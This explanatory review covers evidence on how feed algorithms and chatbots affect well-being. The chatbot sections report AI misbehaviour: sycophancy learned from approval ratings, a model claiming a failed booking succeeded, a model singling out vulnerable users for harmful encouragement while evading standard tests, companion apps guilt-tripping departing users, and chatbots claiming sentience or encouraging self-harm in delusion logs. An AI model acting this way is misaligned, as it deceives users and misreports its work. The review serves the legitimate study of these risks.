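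People reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The two algorithms that significantly worsened these reports added news or posts defying stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more news about the other party may be unpleasant even if it reduces hostility. The team also hadn't tested the algorithms on users beforehand, so poor choices of posts may explain some of the decline.

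A feed that makes people less hostile to their opponents may therefore not make them feel better. It also doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32.

### Feeds in order of time

A simpler approach is to show posts in chronological order. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested this in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), working with Meta around the 2020 US election. The study included more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, some of whom saw chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarization didn't change significantly.

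This is only limited evidence about how Facebook's usual algorithm affects feelings. The chronological feed changed several things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones, and these changes could have opposite effects on mood. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out that Facebook had used emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group's feed may have been less inflammatory than usual.

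Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Affective polarization again didn't change significantly. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

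The same could be true of mood, so turning an algorithm off for a few weeks may remove only part of its effect. But both studies focused on politics, and neither reported an effect on everyday emotions comparable to the figures for anger and sadness above.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of removing Facebook or Instagram. Before the 2020 election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered about a quarter of these users $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, and the experiment measured the effect of five additional weeks.

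After the election, participants rated their emotional state over the past four weeks. The table shows the improvements in SDs and the changes in phone use, which the researchers tracked for about a quarter of participants.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| More happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |
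| Time on that platform's app | 37 minutes less a day | 20 minutes less a day |
| Time on all apps | 9 minutes less a day | No significant change |

The overall improvement for Facebook was very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement for Instagram was statistically significant by itself, but not after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political. That correction is arguably too strict for someone interested only in emotional state from the start, but the Instagram result is clearly weaker.

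Both improvements were small, at 22% (Facebook) and 15% (Instagram) of the average benefit of psychological interventions. Averaged across the three emotions and two platforms, the change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. But the control groups felt only 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, so leaving either platform offset about half or more of this dip.

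Some groups may have benefited more. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Leaving Facebook produced larger gains among people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and the differences among the four Instagram groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so new studies would need to confirm them.

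Earlier experiments found larger effects on average. Allcott and colleagues identified seven in which people left social media for at least a week. The average improvement was 0.11 SD, but the estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140. Estimates from small experiments vary widely by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish the striking ones, so these experiments are weak evidence that the true effect is much larger than 0.06 SD.

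The researchers also checked what they would have concluded from the same participants without an experiment. Comparing heavy users with light users, or following the same people as their use changed, gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes had the wrong sign. Hundreds of studies rely on such comparisons, so this is a serious problem for them.

### What people did instead

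People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of their freed time on other apps, including Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and web browsers. People who left Instagram spent all of theirs on other apps. The experiments therefore compared one platform with a mixture of alternatives, many of which also rank posts or videos for engagement, rather than with a life without social media.

Suppose every minute on any app lowered mood equally, and time away from the phone had no effect. Leaving Facebook would then remove the harm from only 9 of its 37 minutes, and leaving Instagram would remove none. An experiment could find little benefit from leaving either app, even if all the apps together made people much unhappier.

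The Instagram result suggests that some apps are worse than others. If the improvement is real, it must come from differences between Instagram and the apps that replaced it, since total app time didn't change. Allcott and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for Facebook, though people who left it also spent slightly less time on their phones. The researchers found no evidence that political posts explained the improvement, since people who were more involved in politics didn't benefit significantly more or less than others.

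### Meta's own study and the role of expectations

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the filings, Meta had worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury in about 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then stopped the research and kept quiet about the results, although one of its researchers had written that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison.

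Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had ended the study because its method was flawed. He said the study had found that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this didn't show how the platform itself affected them.

Stone's objection applies to every experiment of this kind. Participants know they have left Facebook, so researchers can't use a placebo as they would in a drug trial. People who expect to feel better may report that they do, or the expectation may actually improve their mood. Either effect would make the platform look more harmful than it is.

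The objection is weaker against Allcott and colleagues, whose control group also left for a week. But people may have expected six weeks off to do more for them than one. Expectations could even explain why the largest estimate was for young women leaving Instagram, since people already worried about that group. However, the best-known reports of Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls didn't come out until 2021, a year after the experiment.

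Project Mercury adds little to the evidence on how large the effect is. Reuters's account gives the direction of the changes but not their size, and the published experiments had already found changes in the same direction. The project matters more as evidence of what Meta knew, which is one of the issues in the lawsuits.

The choice of participants may also exaggerate the benefits of leaving. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to take part in the later experiment, and fewer than 1 in 500 ended up in the main sample. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in party, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't weight for how much people enjoyed Facebook. Those who enjoyed it most would probably have wanted more than $25 a week to leave, and they might also have lost the most by leaving.

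### When a whole college joins

Someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it. Friends may arrange parties there, compare lives and pass on moods they picked up from their feeds.

Suppose that using a platform lowers a student's mood by *a*, and that living among users lowers it by a further *b*, whether or not the student has an account. A student who quits alone gains *a*, while a student whose whole college quits gains *a* + *b*. Experiments on scattered individuals measure only *a*. The value of *b* could also be negative, for example if students use the platform to organize events that improve the mood of users and non-users.

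Facebook's early expansion provides some evidence on whole communities. The site opened at Harvard in 2004 and then spread from college to college. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. This method accounts for lasting differences between colleges and for nationwide trends, but it assumes that without Facebook, mental health would have changed similarly at both groups of colleges.

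The arrival of Facebook worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers estimated to be about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Their evidence suggested that Facebook did this mainly by leading students to compare themselves unfavorably with others. Such comparisons could make students feel worse about their social lives without sadness spreading from one person to another.

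The estimate is about 40% larger than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, but the difference doesn't measure *b*. Allcott and colleagues point out that one study covers college students and the other covers adults of all ages. Facebook had also changed a great deal by 2020, and its user base had grown more than a hundredfold. The uncertainty in the 2020 estimate alone, about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, is wide enough to include the college figure.

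The early Facebook also had no news feed, so the harm to those students didn't come from an algorithm choosing posts to raise engagement. The study is evidence that a social network can affect a whole community's mental health, but it doesn't show how much an optimizing system adds to that effect.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. The students wanted $59 on average, but they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many students apparently used the apps partly because others did, and would have preferred that nobody at their college use them.

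These results show students' preferences, and what they say they would pay may not predict how they would feel. But the results suggest that missing out makes leaving alone less pleasant than leaving together. If so, experiments that take one person at a time off a platform will understate the benefit of removing it from a whole community.

### Short experiments and long exposure

The longest of these experiments lasted a few months, but many people have used social media since childhood. If years of use have affected someone's friendships, sleep or confidence, five weeks away may not repair them. Braghieri and colleagues found larger effects among students who had longer access to Facebook, which fits the idea that some harm accumulates. A short experiment can also overstate the lasting benefit of quitting if people feel better at first because quitting is new, then return to their usual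 mood.

If X ranked hostile posts lower for everyone, people might write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues couldn't test this, because their algorithms changed what participants read but not the rewards for anyone who wrote. They expect polarization would fall more across a whole platform than it did among their volunteers, partly because the rewards for writing would change and partly because less polarized people share posts that are less polarizing.

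This is plausible but untested. Writers could also learn to provoke people in ways the new algorithm doesn't detect. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen cities or countries, then surveying residents, including those who don't use the platform.

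## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot can write a reply for one person and adjust the next reply to that person's answer, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. A conversation can continue for hundreds of turns, and some chatbots also store details about a user from earlier conversations.

Updating a chatbot also matters more than changing a platform's ranking weights, because the update changes the style and judgment behind every reply, while the platform's posts still come from many different authors. In the spring of 2025, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

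*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. But Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put such conversations at only 2.9% of Claude's total, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

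### How training rewards flattery

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It can arise from how developers train chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text, train it on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers score them using several reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

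Flattery is rewarded whenever a score depends on someone's approval. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.9 for quality but 0.6 for approval, because some users dislike criticism. A flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. Which reply gets the higher total depends on how much weight the developers give each signal.

| Weight on quality and approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
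|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.69 | 0.74 |

With these scores, the flattering reply scores higher once quality counts for less than 40% of the total. Training repeats this comparison over a huge number of replies, so a slight advantage for flattery can make the model more flattering in general, even if nobody wants it to be.

The problem is worse because users usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading a reply, before they have tried the advice. Someone who quits a job with a chatbot's encouragement may regret it a month later, but by then their thumbs-up may already be in the training data.

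### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company recognized the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

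The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The last row of the table shows the same shift. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or publicly test each change separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

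OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and released the update.

The case supports part of the earlier argument about feeds, that a company can unintentionally select a harmful system through its own tests. The A/B test measured approval and usage, and the sycophantic version did well on both. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and can block a release because of a model's behavior even when the A/B results are good. In its first statement, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

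OpenAI's accounts show that training on users' approval can change, within days, how a chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people, but they contain no measurements of those people's moods.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

The April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic in general. A model could also learn to flatter or mislead only the people who reward it for doing so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model to get better ratings.

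When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model's tool for booking tickets had failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users with a drug problem or violent impulses wanted encouragement, and the model learned to give it.

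The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable, using background descriptions that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% were independent and gave sensible feedback. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that this also happened when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

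Two attempted remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety data barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking example, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of traveling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problem with the trained models.

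Such extreme results are probably less likely in real training than in this simulation. Companies combine user feedback with other signals, whereas the model in the experiment learned mainly from user ratings. The researchers also set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and nobody knows how many real people would do the same. The largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), was small by current standards. Williams and colleagues argue that better training methods would make manipulation more effective, but they could not get stable results for conversations longer than a couple of turns.

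The finding about the 2% is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that some users reward harmful replies and that the model can recognize those users. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has much more information about its users than the short descriptions in the experiment provided. The behavior would also be harder to notice than the April update. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would see only about two with vulnerable users, and the averages in an A/B test could look excellent.

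### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with real people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

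By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers note that holidays or the season could also explain the changes.

The differences between the groups were small. Adjusted for time spent chatting, loneliness was 0.04 lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.03 lower with the expressive voice. If these figures are points on the four-point loneliness scale, they equal about 0.05 and 0.04 standard deviations. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 but lowered emotional dependence by 0.06.

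Even these estimates are uncertain. People assigned to a voice chatbot used it for about 6 minutes a day, compared with 4 for text. Adjusting for time spent chatting can bias the estimates, because the treatment itself changed it. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

Participants who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they spent less time with other people. The researchers did not assign people to chat for longer, so this finding, the trial's most widely repeated, doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. Someone whose month was going badly might have turned to ChatGPT more. The average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

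In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. They focused on about 6,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode exceptionally heavily. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

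Together, the studies show that ordinary usage data can mislead. On the platform, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, but in the trial, which randomly assigned people to speak or type, text conversations were more emotional. The difference on the platform therefore probably came largely from who chose to speak and what they wanted to talk about.

### Trials that found benefits, and trials that found nothing

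The clearest benefits come from chatbots designed for treatment. In a 2025 trial led by Michael Heinz at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot or waited for access. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had improved by roughly 0.8 SD more in the chatbot group. That is about three times the average benefit of the psychological interventions used as a benchmark earlier, though those programs were not limited to people who were already unwell. Comparisons with a waiting list also tend to overstate a treatment's benefit, since people on the list get no attention and know it. Therabot's developers trained it on dialogues written with the help of mental health experts, so the trial is better evidence of what a chatbot can do than of what training on approval produces.

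Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, can also help in the short term. A review published by the maker of a wellness app, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), describes experiments in which a short session eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which people who used chatbots socially tended to become lonelier, and lonely people tended to turn to chatbots more.

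A longer randomized trial found no clear effect. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion did not change loneliness or human relationships overall, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more. It therefore rules out a large average effect on loneliness over three weeks, but could have missed an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook.

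### Confiding in a companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Overall, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, but the 11.8% of people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users, by about 0.48 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or confided in it more.

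The last result is surprising, because people who confide in others usually have better well-being. In a Stanford University article (2026), Zhang and Zhao suggest that chatbots can't confide anything real in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations. Zhang compares chatbots' companionship to a "social snack".

People may also confide more because they have more troubles. The survey took place at one point in time, and someone going through a divorce might seek company, disclose a great deal and report low well-being whether or not the chatbot was helping. People with fewer close friends were also more likely to seek companionship from the app. The 0.48 SD gap therefore describes the people who use companions and is not an estimate of the companions' effect on them.

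Companionship also overlaps with other uses. Only 11.8% chose it as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Of the 237 people who shared their conversations, 92.9% had at least one that the researchers' software classified as companionship.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to testing the direction of influence because it followed people over time. It reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. If this reflects cause and effect, the harm comes more from losing that contact than from the chatbot conversations themselves. But people withdrawing from friends for other reasons would show the same sequence.

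### Messages at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and purchases, so they benefit when people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user who exchanged four messages and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each of six apps.

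On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used these tactics. The apps' business models may explain the difference, but the audit can't show whether companies wrote these replies into their products, training on engagement produced them, or the characters were simply melodramatic.

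The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, each person said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 1.02 |
| The chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 0.52 |
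| The user hasn't answered a question | 55 seconds | 0.60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.44 |
| The chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.38 |

These effects are large for this subject, but they are effects on behavior rather than emotion, and the longest average delay was under two minutes. De Freitas and colleagues also report that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure looks large because people who received a friendly farewell sent only 0.23 more messages on average, compared with 3.6 when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say.

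The researchers attributed the extra engagement to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, probably because many wrote a brief rebuke and left. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely.

The worry about feeds that alter their users assumes that an unpleasant emotion can raise measured engagement, and the result gives this some support. The increase may not last, though, because people who received such messages in a further experiment felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured how long users stayed after saying goodbye would favor these tactics, while one that counted subscribers a year later might not. The participants were also paid and new to the chatbot, and people with a long attachment to a companion chatbot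 could respond quite differently.

### Grief after an update

Companies can change how a chatbot behaves after people have become attached to that behavior. Boles describes a 2026 study in which De Freitas and others analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4o and which was reportedly less sycophantic.

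The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their companion was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used words about mental health, such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the change in posts. But these are percentages of posts rather than of people. Upset users tend to write more than contented ones, who have little reason to post, and some negative posts were presumably ordinary product complaints. De Freitas also expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person.

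Users' attachment to a chatbot makes its sycophancy harder to correct. If a company makes its chatbot less flattering, some users will object, and its approval scores may fall. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints by telling users "we hear you all on 4o". When OpenAI later retired 4o, Fortune (2026) reported that some people were trying to build copies of it on their own computers.

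### Delusions in long conversations

The most serious reports concern people who develop delusions (fixed beliefs held despite clear evidence against them) during long conversations with a chatbot. Some have come to believe that the chatbot is conscious or that they have made a historic discovery in physics. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", but Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because psychosis also involves other symptoms, such as hallucinations.

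Moore's team collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, which the researchers labeled with a language model. The model's labels agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

The chatbots rarely showed the skepticism a friend might. More than 80% of their messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the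 chatbot.

Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages about romance or friendship. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have prompted it.

These logs can't establish how common such cases are or how often the chatbot causes them, because the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. A sycophancy rate of 80% would mean less if ordinary long conversations had a similar rate. Interviewed for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Moore said cautiously that chatbots seem to encourage delusional spirals "or at least play a role in" them.

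Like the teenagers who copied tics from videos, some of these people might have become ill anyway. People have built delusions around new technology for more than a century; in 1919, a psychoanalyst described one about an "influencing machine". Unlike the machines in those delusions, a chatbot replies to the person and can agree with them.

Company statistics cover far more people but have the same gap. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Numbers of this size explain headlines such as SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

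But about 1 in 233 adults worldwide has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's users were typical adults, about 3.4 million of them would have it, so hundreds of thousands might show signs of psychosis in a given week even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill. The figures would also be consistent with ChatGPT having made tens of thousands of people ill.

Medical records have so far revealed individual cases, but not how common they are. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. To estimate how many people become ill because of chatbots, researchers would need to compare similar people whose exposure differed by chance. Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges made such a comparison possible for social media. A chatbot update that reaches all users within two days leaves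 no comparison group among them, though researchers could still compare them with users of other chatbots.

### Attachment and addiction

Many studies describe chatbot users as attached, dependent or addicted, but they don't always mean the same thing by these terms. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% had light to moderate dependence, as measured by the researchers' questionnaire. Yet *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

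*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, December 2, 2026) describes a review by the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues that applied stricter definitions of attachment and addiction. In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort, drawing the confidence to explore from them and being distressed by separation. Addiction means losing control over a habit, letting it displace other priorities or continuing despite real harm. The team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none established attachment or addiction, although people did form bonds that mattered to them.

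This finding is about the quality of the evidence and doesn't show that nobody is addicted. The review was not exhaustive, it covered research only up to 2025, and the records of its original search had been lost. Some of the grief after updates resembles distress at separation, which is only one part of attachment. To demonstrate addiction, researchers would have to follow the same users long enough to see them lose control of their use and continue despite the damage.

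## What small average effects add up to

Feeds and chatbots can clearly change how people feel in the moment, but most of the average changes researchers have measured over weeks or months are below 0.1 standard deviations.

| Change | Outcome | Average effect | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook withheld positive or negative posts for a week | Words of the same kind in users' own posts | 0.02 SD fewer | Not measured |
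| Twitter's ranked feed instead of the latest tweets | Anger while reading | 0.27 SD more | Not measured |
| An extension moved hostile posts down on X for a week | Anger in the feed | About 5 points less out of 100 | No significant effect on emotions after the week |
| Five new algorithms on three platforms | Well-being | 0.003 SD worse, not significant | Measured after 3 to 4 months |
| An extension hid toxic posts for six weeks | Symptoms of anxiety and depression | 0.15 SD worse | Still worse at 12 weeks |
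| People left Facebook for five weeks longer than a control group | Emotional state | 0.060 SD better | Not reported |
| People left Instagram for five weeks longer than a control group | Emotional state | 0.041 SD better | Not reported |
| Facebook arrived at American colleges | Mental health | 0.085 SD worse | Larger with longer access |
| People spoke to ChatGPT's neutral voice instead of typing | Loneliness | About 0.05 SD less | Not reported |
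| Patients used a therapy chatbot for four weeks | Symptoms of depression | About 0.8 SD better | Similar four weeks later |

The most surprising result is that hiding toxic posts made people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, studied 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit with a browser extension installed. For some of them, the extension hid posts and comments that a program rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. These people became more anxious, depressed and lonely than the control group. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect.

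The researchers suggest that toxic posts often come from friends or political allies, so hiding these posts cuts people off from what those around them are arguing about. The effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook, 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, and only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics rather than friendships.

This result needs replication. If it is right, hiding some posts does more harm than leaving Facebook altogether does good. One of the algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested moved toxic posts down on the same three platforms. Well-being hardly changed, though people could still scroll to those posts. The 0.15 SD effect also has a wide 95% confidence interval, about 0.05 to 0.25 SD.

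### People near a threshold

A small average shift can push many people past a threshold if a large population is exposed to it. Suppose 5% of adults have serious distress, defined as a score above some cutoff. If distress is normally distributed, the cutoff is 1.645 SD above the average. When everyone's distress rises by *d* SD, the share above the cutoff becomes the share of the original distribution more than 1.645 − *d* SD above its average.

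| Rise in everyone's distress (SD) | Share above the cutoff | Extra people among 200 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 420,000 |
| 0.06 | 5.65% | 1.3 million |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 3.5 million |
| 0.37 | 10.1% | 10.2 million |

The last row uses the rise in distress among young Americans between 2008 and 2022. A rise of that size would double the share above this cutoff. A rise of 0.06 SD, the same size as the effect of leaving Facebook, would increase the share by 13%. The proportional increase is larger for rarer conditions. If 1% of people started above the cutoff, the same 0.06 SD shift would raise the share to 1.17%, an increase of 17%.

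The 1.3 million people who crossed the cutoff were already just below it, and each became only 0.06 SD more distressed, like everyone else. The count describes the same small shift and is not evidence of additional harm, even though 1.3 million sounds like an epidemic.

The estimate is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the effect of leaving Facebook runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, which would give between 600,000 and 2 million people. If only 40% of adults used the system and nobody else was affected, the central estimate would fall to about 520,000.

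### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that distress is normally distributed and that everyone's distress rises by the same amount and stays higher. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

The shape of the distribution matters because it determines how many people are just below the cutoff. Many people report almost no distress and a few report a great deal, so real scores may be skewed. In an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, a rise of 0.06 SD would push about 620,000 people past a cutoff that 5% already exceeded. This is about half as many as in a normal distribution.

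How long the shift lasts can matter even more. If distress rose by 0.06 SD for one week a year, 1.3 million more people would be above the cutoff during that week, but the average increase over the year would be only 25,000. A one-week rise would also be too short for a diagnosis of depression, which requires two weeks of symptoms.

The shift may also be uneven. An average rise of 0.02 SD could come from 2% of people becoming a full SD more distressed while nobody else changed. The number who crossed the cutoff would then depend on how distressed those people were to begin with.

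| Who becomes more distressed | Share above the cutoff | Extra people among 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.02 SD | 5.2% | 420,000 |
| A random 2%, by 1 SD | 5.4% | 840,000 |
| 2% who are within 1 SD below the cutoff, by 1 SD | 7% | 4 million |
| 2% who are already above the cutoff, by 1 SD | 5% | None |

The same average effect can therefore add 4 million people to the count or none. If the most distressed people got worse, the count wouldn't change, although this might be the most harmful of the four cases.

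The toxic-post experiment reported both an average effect and the change in the share of people above a threshold, so the two can be compared. If everyone in a normal distribution shifted by 0.15 SD, the share above a cutoff would rise by at most 6 percentage points, and only if the cutoff were close to the average. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12.1 points.

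The hidden posts may have had most of their effect on people near the cutoff. Chance is another possible explanation, since the reported *p*-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. The researchers also counted people who passed the cutoff for either anxiety or depression, which allows a somewhat larger rise than a single scale would.

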